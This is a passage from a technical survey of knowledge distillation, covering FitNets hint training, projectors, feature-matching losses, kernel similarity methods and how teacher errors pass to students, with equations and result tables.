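where p and q are again the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Training pushes the student to give class k some probability whenever the teacher does, and the push grows with α. If the teacher is certain of the correct label, $p_k$ is zero and the teacher adds nothing that the label did not already supply. The teacher's own contribution thus consists entirely of its departures from the labels.

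This explains well why the overconfident TinyImageNet teacher had so little influence. It explains the asymmetry less well, because the probability a teacher gives to wrong classes also carries the useful information that Hinton and colleagues described, such as the resemblance between a BMW and a garbage truck. The formula does not distinguish this information from the teacher's errors. It also applies only to outputs, and Mason-Williams and colleagues say they have no equivalent derivation for feature matching. A teacher that reproduces every training label perfectly still has feature maps that the labels do not determine, so a feature-matching student would have something to copy.

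There is better evidence that a specific error can pass from teacher to student. The researchers trained a Nano-GPT teacher on a text in which they had changed every "the" to "tha". When they tested its students on prompts ending in "th", the label-only control continued with "tha" 106 times on average, presumably often as the start of words like "that". The distilled student at α = 0.9 did so 436 times, close to the teacher's 454, while the uniform-target control at the same weight did so 127 times. These results show that errors can transfer, but not that they transfer more easily than correct answers.

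Shared errors are also good evidence of fidelity. Two networks can agree on a correct answer because both have learned the task, but a rate of identical mistakes above the controls' is hard to explain without the teacher's influence. Shared errors don't have to reduce accuracy. In Nano-GPT, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 58.1% while agreement on the teacher's errors also rose, so most of the newly shared mistakes must have replaced other mistakes.

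### A short test protocol

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that how well a student retains its teacher's score should not be the default evidence that distillation worked.

1. Check the match on the training inputs, for whichever signal the student copies. If it is poor, later failures may simply mean that training did not work.
2. Train several label-only controls, preferably from the same starting weights as the students, and compare runs in pairs that share a random seed.
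3. Train a control with an uninformative target at the same loss weight, and another by the full procedure from an independent teacher. For feature or attention matching, the independent teacher is usually the more telling control, because it supplies realistic maps.
4. On inputs that neither network trained on, measure accuracy, top-1 agreement and the divergence between the full probabilities, for students and controls alike.
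5. Report agreement separately for inputs the teacher gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Give the controls' raw rates, and express each gain as a share of the disagreement that remained.
6. Choose a property that the teacher has and the label-only control lacks, such as insensitivity to colour. Test the student for it, then repeat the distillation with a teacher that lacks the property.

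## Matching whole feature maps: the FitNets procedure

In 2014, researchers who compressed networks by distillation usually gave the student about as many layers as its teacher, or fewer. Romero and colleagues wanted students that were deeper than the teacher but much thinner, with fewer channels in each layer. Halving the width of every convolutional layer cuts the computation to about a quarter, and extra depth can make up for some of the lost width. But deep, thin networks were very hard to train at the time, even with a teacher's softened outputs as guidance. The team therefore trained the first part of the student to predict features from inside the teacher before training the whole network. They called these students FitNets.

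### The hint, the guided layer and the projector

The first step is to choose a hidden layer of the trained teacher, whose feature map serves as the hint, and a student layer, called the guided layer, that will learn to predict it. Romero and colleagues chose a layer near the middle of each network. In their largest student for CIFAR-10, which had 19 layers, the 11th layer learned to predict the output of the second layer of a five-layer teacher.

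The student's feature map usually has fewer channels than the hint, so the two cannot be subtracted directly. A projector on top of the guided layer converts one shape into the other. Write $u(x)$ for the hint that the teacher computes from picture x, $v(x; W_g)$ for the output of the guided layer, where $W_g$ stands for all the student's weights up to that point, and $r$ for the projector with weights $W_r$. The hint loss is

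$$L_{\text{hint}}(W_g, W_r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert\, u(x) - r\big(v(x; W_g);\, W_r\big) \big\rVert^2$$

This loss is half the sum of squared differences over every channel and position. The projector has to end in the same non-linearity as the hint layer so that, for example, if the hint layer never produces negative numbers, the projector doesn't either.

Suppose at one position the student has two channels with values (1, 2) and the teacher has three with values (1, 2, 4). A projector that keeps the two student values and appends their sum gives (1, 2, 3), so the loss at that position is ½ × 1² = 0.5. Training can reduce this loss by changing the projector, the student's features, or both. The student's features therefore only have to predict the teacher's, not equal them.

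The projector can easily become larger than the student. Suppose the hint has 8 × 8 positions with 128 channels, and the guided layer has 8 × 8 positions with 32 channels. A fully connected projector links each of the student's 2,048 numbers to each of the teacher's 8,192, which takes 16,777,216 weights, nearly seven times as many as the whole 19-layer student has. Romero and colleagues therefore used a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. With k × k filters it needs k × k × 32 × 128 weights, so a 1 × 1 convolution needs only 4,096.

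If the student's grid is $N_g$ positions wide and the hint's is $N_h$, the filter width $k$ must satisfy $N_g - k + 1 = N_h$. Equal grids give $k = 1$. A 16 × 16 guided layer would need 9 × 9 filters to match an 8 × 8 hint. These filters would have 331,776 weights in total, still about a fiftieth as many as the fully connected projector in the first example.

### The two stages of training

With the layers chosen, the algorithm runs as follows.

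1. Freeze the trained teacher, and give the student and the projector small random weights.
2. For each batch of pictures, run the teacher up to the hint layer and the student up to the guided layer. Compute the hint loss and update the projector and the student's lower layers. The student's upper layers take no part.
3. When the hint loss stops improving on validation images, discard the projector.
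4. Train the whole student by logit distillation, starting from the lower layers that the hint has trained and upper layers that are still random.

The loss in the last step is

$$L = H\big(y,\, q(1)\big) + \lambda\, H\big(p(T),\, q(T)\big)$$

with a temperature T of 3 and a λ that falls steadily from 4 to 1 during training. This formula has no T² factor. In the form of the loss that Hinton and colleagues used, where α is the weight on the teacher, it corresponds to an α that falls from about 0.31 to 0.10. FitNets thus relied on the labels a good deal more than Hinton and colleagues had found best.

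Romero and colleagues lowered λ during training because pictures on which the teacher is confident affect the student more than pictures on which the teacher's probabilities are nearly even. A high λ at the start therefore emphasises the easy examples, and a lower one later gives the harder examples more influence. They compare the whole procedure to a curriculum, in which the student first learns intermediate concepts from the hint and then the full task.

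The second stage does not use the hint loss, so nothing keeps the lower layers close to the teacher's features, and a finished FitNet may have drifted far from them. Romero and colleagues' released code has an optional setting that scales the learning rate of the pre-trained layers in this stage, which would limit the drift.

### Results

The team measured both accuracy and speed on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Multiplications per picture | Speed relative to teacher | Accuracy |
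| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 5 | about 9M | 725M | 1 | 90.18% |
| FitNet 1 | 11 | 250K | 30M | 13.4 | 89.01% |
| FitNet 2 | 11 | 862K | 108M | 4.6 | 91.06% |
| FitNet 3 | 13 | 1.6M | 392M | 1.4 | 91.10% |
| FitNet 4 | 19 | about 2.5M | 382M | 1.5 | 91.61% |

Three of the four students were more accurate than the teacher. The 19-layer student was also more accurate than its teacher on CIFAR-100, at 64.96% against 63.54%, and nearly matched it on photographs of house numbers, with an error of 2.42% against 2.38%.

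Unlike the comparisons above, the MNIST experiment isolates the effect of the hint, because Romero and colleagues trained the same six-layer convolutional student in three ways. Its error was 1.9% with labels alone, 0.65% with logit distillation and 0.51% with hints as well. The teacher, with twelve times as many parameters, had an error of 0.55%. On the 10,000 test images, logit distillation reduced the student's mistakes by about 125, and adding the hint reduced them by about 14 more. That second reduction is small enough that another random initialisation might have changed it noticeably.

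Hints had a larger effect in a test where students classified small image patches as faces or non-faces. They lowered the error of the thinner of two students from 4.58% to 2.55%. The other student did about six times as many multiplications, and its error fell only from 1.95% to 1.85%.

The most informative experiment tested depth. The researchers fixed the number of multiplications per image at about 30 million or 107 million, then added layers, which meant making deeper networks thinner. With the smaller budget, training on labels failed for networks of more than five layers, and logit distillation failed for more than seven. Training with hints succeeded with up to 13 layers, according to the paper's text, though the architectures listed for this experiment stop at 11. Among students trained with hints, those with 11 layers outperformed those with five by 3.4 percentage points on the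 smaller budget and 4.1 on the larger.

### A better starting point

Students trained with and without hints go through the same logit distillation and differ only in their starting weights. Romero and colleagues therefore attributed the benefit of hints to a better starting point. The loss of a very deep network has many flat regions and poor local minima, and they argued that the first stage moves the student to weights from which gradient descent can make progress.

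They also tried to get the same benefit without a teacher's features, by training the middle of the 19-layer student to predict the correct labels. When they did this as a separate first stage, the network failed to learn in the second stage, with either labels alone or logit distillation. Adding the label loss at the middle layer in a single run also failed with either loss at the output. The network trained only when labels were used at every layer, and it then reached 88.2% accuracy, more than three points below the student with a hint. The team suspected that training the middle layer to predict labels makes the lower layers discard information that the upper layers still need. They did not report a trial that combined the teacher's hint and logit distillation in a single run, which later became the usual method.

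Romero and colleagues also offered a second explanation, that the hint acts as a regulariser. With the larger budget, a seven-layer network could be trained without hints and reached 89.45%, and hints raised this to 90.1%. This only weakly supports regularisation, because a better optimum would raise test accuracy too. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether the student with the hint also had the lower training loss.

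The same idea limits how deep in the student the guided layer should sit. The hint constrains every layer up to that one and leaves only the layers above it free, so a deeper guided layer is more likely to over-constrain the network. FitNets therefore places it in the middle. This choice is in tension with the finding by Ojha and colleagues that hints nearer the output pass on more of the teacher's colour invariance. A position that avoids over-constraining the student may also teach it little about how the teacher generalises.

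### Training the same networks without a teacher

The difficulty that hints overcame came partly from the random initial weights. In the CIFAR experiments, Romero and colleagues drew them uniformly between −0.005 and 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.0029. A 3 × 3 filter over 16 channels adds up 144 products, so the layer's typical output is about √144 × 0.0029 ≈ 0.035 times the size of its input. Five such layers shrink the signal by a factor of about 20 million. The optimiser they used divides each gradient by its recent average size, which offsets some of this, but the upper layers still start with almost no information about the picture. A hint helps because its loss acts directly on the middle of the network, so the error signal has fewer layers to cross.

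Mishkin and Matas (2015), in *All you need is a good init*, trained the same architectures in one stage without a teacher. They gave each layer random orthonormal weights, ran a batch of images through the network, and rescaled the weights layer by layer until every layer's output had a variance of one. FitNet 1 trained easily with this method or any of three standard initialisations, whichever optimiser or activation function they tried. FitNet 4 was harder to train. One standard initialisation failed and another reached 91.75% accuracy, about the same as with hints, while their own method reached 93.94%.

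Other researchers changed the architecture. In the highway networks of Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, each layer computes

$$y = H(x)\,T(x) + x\,\big(1 - T(x)\big)$$

where H is the ordinary transformation and T is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that decides how much of the input passes through unchanged. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced residual networks, or ResNets, which drop the gate and simply add the input back, $y = F(x) + x$. Both designs give signals and gradients a direct route through the network.

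| Network | Teacher | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FitNet 1 | yes | 11 | 250K | 89.01% |
| Highway version of FitNet 1 | no | 11 | 236K | 89.18% |
| FitNet 4 | yes | 19 | 2.5M | 91.61% |
| Highway version of FitNet 4 | no | 19 | 2.3M | 92.46% |
| FitNet 4, rescaled initial weights | no | 19 | 2.5M | 93.94% |
| ResNet-32 | no | 32 | 0.46M | 92.49% |
| ResNet-110 | no | 110 | 1.7M | 93.57% |

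The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FitNets. Mishkin and Matas and the residual-network researchers flipped and randomly shifted their training images, while Romero and colleagues only flipped theirs. The figures for the larger highway network and ResNet-110 are also the best of five runs, which averaged 92.28% and 93.39% respectively. On MNIST, where Mishkin and Matas used no augmentation, their error was 0.48%, compared with 0.51% for the FitNet trained with hints, a difference of three images.

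Even so, these networks provide the label-only controls that were missing from the 2014 experiments because they would not train. Other ways of making the network trainable worked at least as well as the hint, which supports the idea that the hint provided a better starting point. This also removes most of the reason to think that FitNets were accurate because they had learned the teacher's features. Romero and colleagues did not measure how often student and teacher agreed, so their experiments provide little evidence about fidelity.

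Still deeper networks were hard to train even with sensible initial weights. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* reports results on ImageNet for plain networks, which have no shortcut connections. These networks had sensible initial weights and used batch normalisation, which keeps signals from fading. The 34-layer network still had a higher training error than the 18-layer one, and its validation error was 28.5% against 27.9%. With shortcuts added, the 34-layer network's validation error fell to 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for the 18-layer network with shortcuts.

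### Later practice

Once students could be trained directly, the separate first stage lost most of its purpose in image classification. The usual method now adds the hint loss to the distillation loss and trains student and projector together:

$$L = L_{\text{KD}} + \beta\, L_{\text{hint}}$$

Here $L_{\text{KD}}$ is the logit distillation loss and β is the loss weight. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, for example, Balachandran and Prashant (2026) train a student and a 1 × 1 projector in a single run of 200 passes through the data. This gives lower accuracy than logit distillation alone in all their comparisons.

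In the original procedure, the hint only determines where the second stage starts, and the student can then move away from the teacher's features if they hurt its classification. In joint training, the hint loss applies until the end, so any conflict between matching the features and classifying well persists in the finished network, to a degree set by β. Some methods even reverse the original order. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) raises the weight of its feature terms gradually from zero, because the student's features are unstable early in training. Its projector, too, is trained with the student and removed before use.

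Two-stage training is still used when the student is hard to train. In *MobileBERT*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020) compressed the language model BERT into a transformer that kept all 24 layers of the large version but made each much narrower. They redesigned the teacher so that its features had the same width as the student's, so no projector was needed. Matching the features and self-attention maps first and then distilling the outputs worked better than combining all three in a single loss. They explained that the teacher's internal features may not be the best ones for the student, so it benefits from a stage in which it no longer has to match them.

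Researchers now use this approach to convert large language models. Self-attention requires a lot of computation on long texts, so they replace it with mechanisms that require less and keep a summary of fixed size. The student keeps most of the teacher's weights and has to learn the new parts. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) first trained each replacement layer to reproduce the output of the teacher's attention layer, using 100 million tokens of text, and then trained the whole network to match the teacher's outputs, using 250 to 700 million more. When they skipped the first step, the loss levelled off at a higher value and longer training did not bring it down. When they froze the feed-forward layers and token embeddings in the second step, the student performed much worse, so evidently some of the copied weights needed to change.

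Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, use the same order. They first minimise the squared error on each layer's output, then distil the whole network. In the second stage they put a weight of 0.9 on the correct next token and 0.1 on the teacher's probabilities, because students that learned from the teacher alone performed worse. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) also aligns hidden states before distilling the outputs.

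A feature-matching stage can do harm here too. *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) tests an existing conversion method with and without such a stage. The method first aligns the new layers with the teacher's self-attention, then distils the outputs. Adding 200 million tokens of hidden-state matching between these two stages raised the student's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 58.4 to 75.6 in one comparison and by at least 29% in the other two. The added stage did not replace any other training, so a smaller budget cannot explain the worse results. The researchers suspect that the extra matching imposes conflicting constraints on a student whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

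## Why a low feature-matching error can leave the student no better

Full-feature matching often adds little to training on labels. Liu, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Consistent Feature Distillation*, collect accuracies from an earlier benchmark for ten teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100. Here are five of the pairs, with accuracy in per cent:

| Teacher → student | Labels only | Full-feature matching | Logit distillation |
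| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 73.26 | 73.58 | 74.92 |
| ResNet-56 → ResNet-20 | 69.06 | 69.21 | 70.66 |
| ResNet-32x4 → ResNet-8x4 | 72.50 | 73.50 | 73.33 |
| ResNet-32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | 70.50 | 73.59 | 74.07 |
| ResNet-50 → MobileNetV2 | 64.60 | 63.16 | 67.35 |

WRN is a wide version of ResNet, and ShuffleNet and MobileNet are families of small convolutional networks. Logit distillation gave the better student in nine of the ten pairs. In the two pairs with a MobileNetV2 student, feature matching did worse than training without a teacher. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether such students failed to match the features or matched them without benefit. Balachandran and Prashant conclude from their own comparisons that successful matching was not enough to raise accuracy.

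### Squared error favours large features

Suppose a teacher computes two features, a and b, from each picture. Feature a has a mean of zero and a variance of 100, and is independent of the class. Feature b is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the two classes are equally common. The teacher's classifier uses only b, so it is always right. The student has only one channel, which a linear projector maps to two numbers for comparison with (a, b).

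| Student's channel | Mean squared error | Share of the teacher's energy matched | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| copies a | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| copies b | 100 | 1% | 100% |

Energy here means the average squared size of the features, which is 100 + 1 = 101. The student that copies a has a hundredth of the error of the student that copies b, but it classifies at chance. No other one-channel student has a lower error, because with a linear projector the best match lies along the directions in which the teacher's features vary most. Training on labels as well would move the student towards b, by an amount that depends on the loss weight.

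Dividing each teacher channel by its standard deviation would make the two errors equal, so the loss would weight the useful and useless features equally instead of favouring the useless one.

Liu, Kan and colleagues give an example in which both features affect the output. The last step of their network computes $m_1^4 + 5m_2^2$ from two features. If the teacher's features are (4, 4), its output is 336. Students with features (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same squared error in their features, but their outputs are 161 and 301.

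They also measured this effect in a trained ResNet-32x4. They drew 512 random directions and moved the intermediate features of CIFAR-100 images the same distance along each. Accuracy fell by 10.69% when they always chose the least harmful direction and by 24.42% when they always chose the most harmful one. The true range is probably wider, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space mixes sensitive features with insensitive ones.

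Energy can also be a misleading measure of whether a student has room for the teacher's features. *CAFE* (Liu, Moratelli and colleagues, 2026) found that 640 dimensions held about 99% of the energy of the features in a 1,024-channel speech recogniser, and took this as evidence that a 640-channel student had enough capacity. The student may well have had enough, but the energy figure doesn't establish this, because in the example above the missing 1% was the only part that mattered.

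### The same function in other coordinates

A network's features have no fixed coordinates. Suppose the teacher's next layer multiplies the feature vector h by a weight matrix W. Take any rotation or reflection R, which is a matrix with $R^\top R = I$, and build a second teacher with features Rh and next-layer weights $WR^\top$. Its output is

$$W R^\top R\, h = W h$$

so the two teachers agree on every possible input. A student that matches the features of one can still have a large error against the other.

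Swapping two channels is the simplest case. Without a projector, a student that computes (a, b) has zero error against the teacher in the example above. Against a teacher with features (b, a), its squared error is $(a-b)^2 + (b-a)^2$, which averages 202. A student whose channels were always zero would have an average error of 101.

Most rotations are impossible in a real network because the non-linearity between layers acts on each channel separately. Channels can still be swapped, and with the common ReLU non-linearity, which sets negative numbers to zero, they can also be rescaled. Multiplying a channel by 10 and dividing the weights the next layer applies to it by 10 doesn't change the output. In the example, the student with the lowest error copied a only because of how the teacher's features were scaled. If the teacher had computed a/10 and 10b, the variances would be 1 and 100, and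 the student with the lowest error would copy b, the useful feature.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* reports evidence that a student can learn from its teacher without using the same channels for the same features. It compares teacher and student features channel by channel on test images in self-distillation. Alignment was low even when the two networks started from the same weights, although distillation had made their predictions agree more.

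Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity measure that Stanton and colleagues used, doesn't depend on rotation. With the features of many examples as the rows of S for the student and T for the teacher, and each column centred on zero, its linear form is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert S^\top T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert S^\top S\rVert_F\,\lVert T^\top T\rVert_F}$$

where the F marks the square root of the sum of squared entries. By this measure, output distillation alone can bring the features close together. *Distilling a Geospatial Foundation Model into Compact Surface-Water Segmenters* (2026) reports high CKA in the deep layers of a student trained on the teacher's logits, and gives this as the reason for not using feature matching, which had little alignment left to add.

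CKA still gives more weight to large features. In the two-feature example, CKA with the teacher is 0.99995 for the student that copies a and 0.01 for the student that copies b.

### What a learned projector can hide

A learned linear projector removes much of the problem with coordinates. If the student's features are an invertible linear mixture of the teacher's, a projector can undo the mixture and bring the error to zero. Rotating the teacher's features makes no difference, because the projector can include the same rotation. The scale of the teacher's channels still matters, which is why a projector did not help in the two-feature example.

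This freedom can hurt the student's classifier. Suppose the teacher computes (a, b) and the student computes (a, b/1000). The projector multiplies the student's second channel by 1,000, and the match is perfect. After training, the engineer removes the projector, so the classifier receives a second channel a thousand times weaker than the teacher's. The usual penalty on large weights makes it harder for the classifier to learn to use that channel.

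A large non-linear projector can do even more of the computation needed to match the hint. In the extreme case, the student's layer passes the image on unchanged and a projector as big as the teacher's lower layers computes the hint, so the loss is zero even though the student has learned nothing.

Miles and Mikolajczyk (2023), in *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation*, worked out how a linear projector changes during training. Let $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ hold the student's and teacher's features, one row per example, and let $W_p$ be the projector. Gradient descent on $\tfrac12\lVert Z_s W_p - Z_t\rVert^2$ moves the projector in the direction

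$$Z_s^\top Z_t - Z_s^\top Z_s\, W_p$$

The projector's weights $W_p$ settle where their update is zero, so they come to summarise the correlations between the student's features $Z_s$ and the teacher's features $Z_t$ over many past batches. The student's features receive the gradient $(Z_s W_p - Z_t)\,W_p^\top$, which passes through the projector. If the projector shrinks some direction almost to nothing, the student gets almost no gradient along that direction. A projector may even lower its loss by shrinking its whole output towards zero.

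Miles and Mikolajczyk found that the choice of feature normalisation strongly affects this shrinkage. With a MobileNetV2 student on a fifth of ImageNet, accuracy was 50.89% without distillation, 52.91% with each feature vector scaled to unit length and 56.09% with batch normalisation. The projector collapsed fewer directions under the more accurate schemes. Larger projectors did not reliably help. Their outputs became less and less correlated with the student's features, a sign that they were learning features of their own.

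Miles, Elezi and Deng (2024), in *V_kD*, therefore restricted the projector to matrices P with $PP^\top = I$. For any two student feature vectors z and z′, written as rows,

$$(zP)(z'P)^\top = z\,PP^\top z'^\top = z\,z'^\top$$

so the projector can turn the student's features within the teacher's space but cannot stretch or squash them. It could not have rescued the student with b/1000. On ImageNet their method improved on earlier ones by up to 4.4% in relative terms, though it also normalises the teacher's features, and some of the gain may come from that.

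Replacing learned projectors with a fixed one did not produce clearly better students in *RAPID* (Swift and Psounis, 2026), although it should have if learned projectors absorb much of what the student should learn. Swift and Psounis call this absorption "dilution" and prevent it with an untrained random matrix that compresses the teacher's features to the student's width and approximately preserves the distances between examples. In four comparisons with small language models, average scores on reasoning tests were within 0.15 percentage points of those with a learned projector. When they matched more kinds of activation, the random matrix was slightly better for one student and 1.67 points worse for the other.

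These results suggest that dilution was not the main obstacle, but they are weak evidence. The two methods also weighted their losses differently, and many scores on the four-option tests were near the 25% expected from guessing, which makes differences between the methods hard to detect. *Improved Feature Distillation via Projector Ensemble* (2022) reports that projecting the teacher's features works less well than projecting the student's. *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (2025) finds that a fixed linear projector cannot reliably match a narrow student to a wide teacher.

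### The layers that read the features

A feature affects the prediction only through the layers after it, and these differ between teacher and student. Liu, Kan and colleagues tested how much this matters by attaching extra classifiers, or branches, to intermediate layers of a ResNet-32x4 teacher. They trained each branch on the teacher's features, then gave it the student's projected features. The students had trained with labels, logit distillation and squared-error feature matching.

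| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | ResNet-8x4 | ShuffleNetV1 | ShuffleNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-stage features, read by the teacher's branch | 78.00 | 77.21 | 77.69 |
| Third-stage features, read by the teacher's branch | 76.14 | 73.61 | 73.80 |
| The student's own output | 75.89 | 76.77 | 76.49 |

With the teacher's own features, the branches scored 78.68% at the second stage and 78.37% at the third. The students' second-stage features gave scores close to the teacher's, and in all three cases the branches predicted more accurately from those features than the student itself did. The useful information had reached the middle of the student, but its remaining layers did not make full use of it. Part of the difference comes from the branches being larger than the teacher's own remaining layers.

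At the third stage, the two ShuffleNets did about three points better with their own classifiers than with the teacher's branch. Their features had come to suit the student's classifier better than one trained on the teacher. The matching error, whether high or low, does not by itself show how useful the features are to the student.

Matching one layer also does little to constrain the others. *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs* (2021) found that students could mimic a chosen layer well while their other layers differed greatly from the teacher's. Layers farther from the matched one had learned less reliable concepts.

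### Between the training examples

The hint loss may compare tens of thousands of numbers per picture, but only for pictures in the training set. A teacher channel might output 1 when a picture shows wheels and 0 otherwise, while a student channel does the same for headlights. If every car in the training set shows both, and no other picture shows either, the two channels match perfectly in training. But for a car seen from the side with its headlights hidden, the teacher channel outputs 1 and the student channel outputs 0.

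*Feature Kernel Distillation* (He and Ozay, 2022) builds on a theoretical model by Allen-Zhu and Li in which each class has two such attributes, and a small share μ of pictures shows only one of them. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, with enough classes and channels, a simple convolutional network trained on labels almost certainly classifies every training picture correctly but gets about half of the one-attribute test pictures wrong. The network learns only one attribute per class, and its random starting weights determine which. Two networks can therefore both classify every training picture correctly while relying on different attributes.

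A stronger penalty on the matching error cannot help a student that already has zero error on the training pictures. The student needs pictures that separate the two attributes, or a comparison that reveals the difference.

### Judging features by their effect

One response to these problems is to compare what the features do. Yang, Marinez and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation via Softmax Regression Representation Learning*, passed the student's last features through the teacher's frozen classifier and penalised any difference from the teacher's own logits. With $h_t$ and $h_s$ for the two feature vectors and $W_t$ for the classifier's weights, the loss is

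$$\lVert W_t^\top h_t - W_t^\top h_s\rVert^2 = (h_t-h_s)^\top\, W_t W_t^\top\, (h_t-h_s)$$

This loss is still a squared error, but it weights each direction by how much it affects the output of the teacher's classifier. In the two-feature example, the classifier gives feature a zero weight, so the student that copies feature b has zero loss. Ordinary logit distillation also compares logits, but it uses the student's own classifier, which can change to compensate for poor features.

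Equal outputs imply equal features only if the classifier has at least as many classes as channels. Yang and colleagues argue from equal outputs to equal features, but their CIFAR-100 teacher, a WRN-40-4, has 256 channels in its last layer and 100 classes, so differences in at least 156 dimensions don't affect the loss. This probably helps a small student, which doesn't have to match the teacher in those dimensions.

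Their WRN-16-4 student gave these results on the CIFAR-100 test set, where the teacher's accuracy was 79.50%:

| Training | Accuracy | Distance from teacher's features | KL divergence from teacher's outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 76.97% | 1.48 | 0.596 |
| Direct feature matching | 78.05% | 1.33 | 0.570 |
| Matching through the teacher's classifier | 79.10% | 1.07 | 0.483 |
| Both | 79.58% | 1.01 | 0.460 |

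Logit distillation reached 78.35%. Matching through the classifier brought the student closer to the teacher's features on test images than directly minimising that distance in training did. A different loss weight might have improved direct matching, since the researchers made only a basic search for one. The advantage extended to another dataset, STL-10, where a new linear classifier on the frozen features reached 71.44% after matching through the classifier, 69.3% after direct matching and 68.75% after logit distillation.

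Liu, Kan and colleagues extended this approach to earlier layers. They passed the student's intermediate features through the teacher's remaining layers, and the teacher's features through the student's remaining layers. A ShuffleNetV2 student reached 75.42% with logit distillation alone, 76.49% with squared-error matching added, 77.35% with the functional losses added instead, and 78.18% with both added. Squared-error matching clearly helped this student, and it helped the other two students about as much as the functional losses did.

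The combination may work best because a network maps many different features to the same output. The squared error keeps the student near the features that the teacher produces. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes what can go wrong without this constraint in a common test of similarity, where researchers use a small trained layer to join the first half of one network to the second half of another. If researchers train this layer only for accuracy, it tends to produce features unlike any the second half has received before, and the test may then rate a layer as more similar to another layer than to itself. Training the joining layer to minimise the distance between features avoids these errors.

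SimKD, a 2022 method that Liu, Kan and colleagues also tested, keeps the teacher's classifier and the projector in the finished student, so what the projector has learned remains available. In their tests, it raised a ResNet-8x4 student's accuracy to 77.98%, and to 78.82% when combined with their own losses, but the finished student needs some extra computation to run.

### Matching similarities between examples

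Another response ignores coordinates altogether and compares how each network relates one picture to another. He and Ozay's method uses the feature kernel, the inner product of the last-layer features of two pictures:

$$k(x, x') = \langle h(x), h(x')\rangle$$

Rotating the features leaves every inner product unchanged. The kernel also determines the predictions of a retrained last layer. With a squared-error loss and a penalty λ on the size of the weights, the best last layer gives

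$$f(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1}\, Y$$

where K holds the inner products between all training pictures, k(x) those between x and each training picture, and Y the labels. The individual channels do not appear in the formula. Student and teacher can also have different widths, or even different sets of classes.

The method penalises the squared difference between the two networks' kernels over pairs of pictures, after scaling each picture's similarity with itself to 1. He and Ozay explain the benefit using the example of a cat whose eyes look like headlights. A teacher that has learned headlights gives this cat some similarity to cars. A student that relies on wheels need not, so matching the teacher's similarity pushes it to learn headlights too. In their theoretical model, distilling from E independent teachers cuts the share of one-attribute pictures that the student misclassifies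 from about 1/2 to about $1/2^{E+1}$, which is a quarter with a single teacher.

| Accuracy (%) | Labels only | Logit distillation | Kernel matching | Kernel matching with a penalty on feature size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32x4 → ResNet-8x4 | 72.50 | 73.33 | 74.89 | 75.57 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-13 → VGG-8 | 70.36 | 72.98 | 73.08 | 73.78 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | 70.50 | 74.07 | 74.66 | 75.00 |
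| ImageNet, ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 69.97 | 70.66 | 70.84 | 71.23 |

Much of the lead over logit distillation comes from the penalty on feature size, which uses no information from the teacher. Without the penalty, the lead on ImageNet is only 0.18 points. The table does not include a student trained with the penalty but without a teacher, which would show how much the penalty achieves by itself.

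Matching similarities does not solve the problem of scale either. In the two-feature example, before any normalisation, the mean squared kernel error is 1 for a student that copies only a and 10,000 for a student that copies only b. Multiplying features together favours large ones even more strongly.

Liu, Moratelli and colleagues found a mixed effect in practice when they trained a speech recogniser of 254 million parameters on 25 languages. They added either of two feature losses to logit distillation and measured the word error rate, for which lower is better:

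| Added feature loss | English | Nine multilingual test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.85% | 7.24% |
| Orthogonal projection | 10.18% | 7.22% |
| Similarity (CKA) | 11.25% | 6.83% |

The projection loss, similar to the one from *V_kD*, stopped falling soon after training began. Its gradient was almost perpendicular to the recognition task's (cosine 0.009). The similarity loss fell to about a quarter of its starting value in a separate run without logit distillation. Yet the CKA between student and teacher rose from 0.49 to between 0.83 and 0.87 with either kind of loss, and the researchers conclude that the recognition task itself produced this alignment under the projection loss. In full training, the similarity loss helped the other languages but made English worse. The researchers think the teacher's structure helps in languages where the student has too little data, but adds little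 in English and pulls the shared layers away from what is useful for English.

Leaving English recordings out of the similarity loss hardly helped, because the other languages' gradients still changed the shared layers. The team then used this loss to train only small added modules that English bypasses. The average error rate over the two groups of tests fell from 8.55% to 8.02%, compared with 8.51% for a control with the same modules and no feature loss. The teacher's similarities were therefore useful, provided that training on them did not change the layers English relied on.

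### When the teacher misses part of the task

A student that reproduces its teacher perfectly also reproduces its teacher's errors. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses this in a model with three networks: a "true teacher" $t_0$ that defines the correct answers, the teacher $t$ and the student $s$. Each network has one hidden layer, whose units apply an S-shaped function to their inputs. The network's output is the sum of the units' values divided by the square root of the number of units. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors.

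The units of the true teacher fall into two groups. A unit in group g receives

$$\sqrt{t_d}\,U_g + \sqrt{t_o}\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\delta}\,U_3$$

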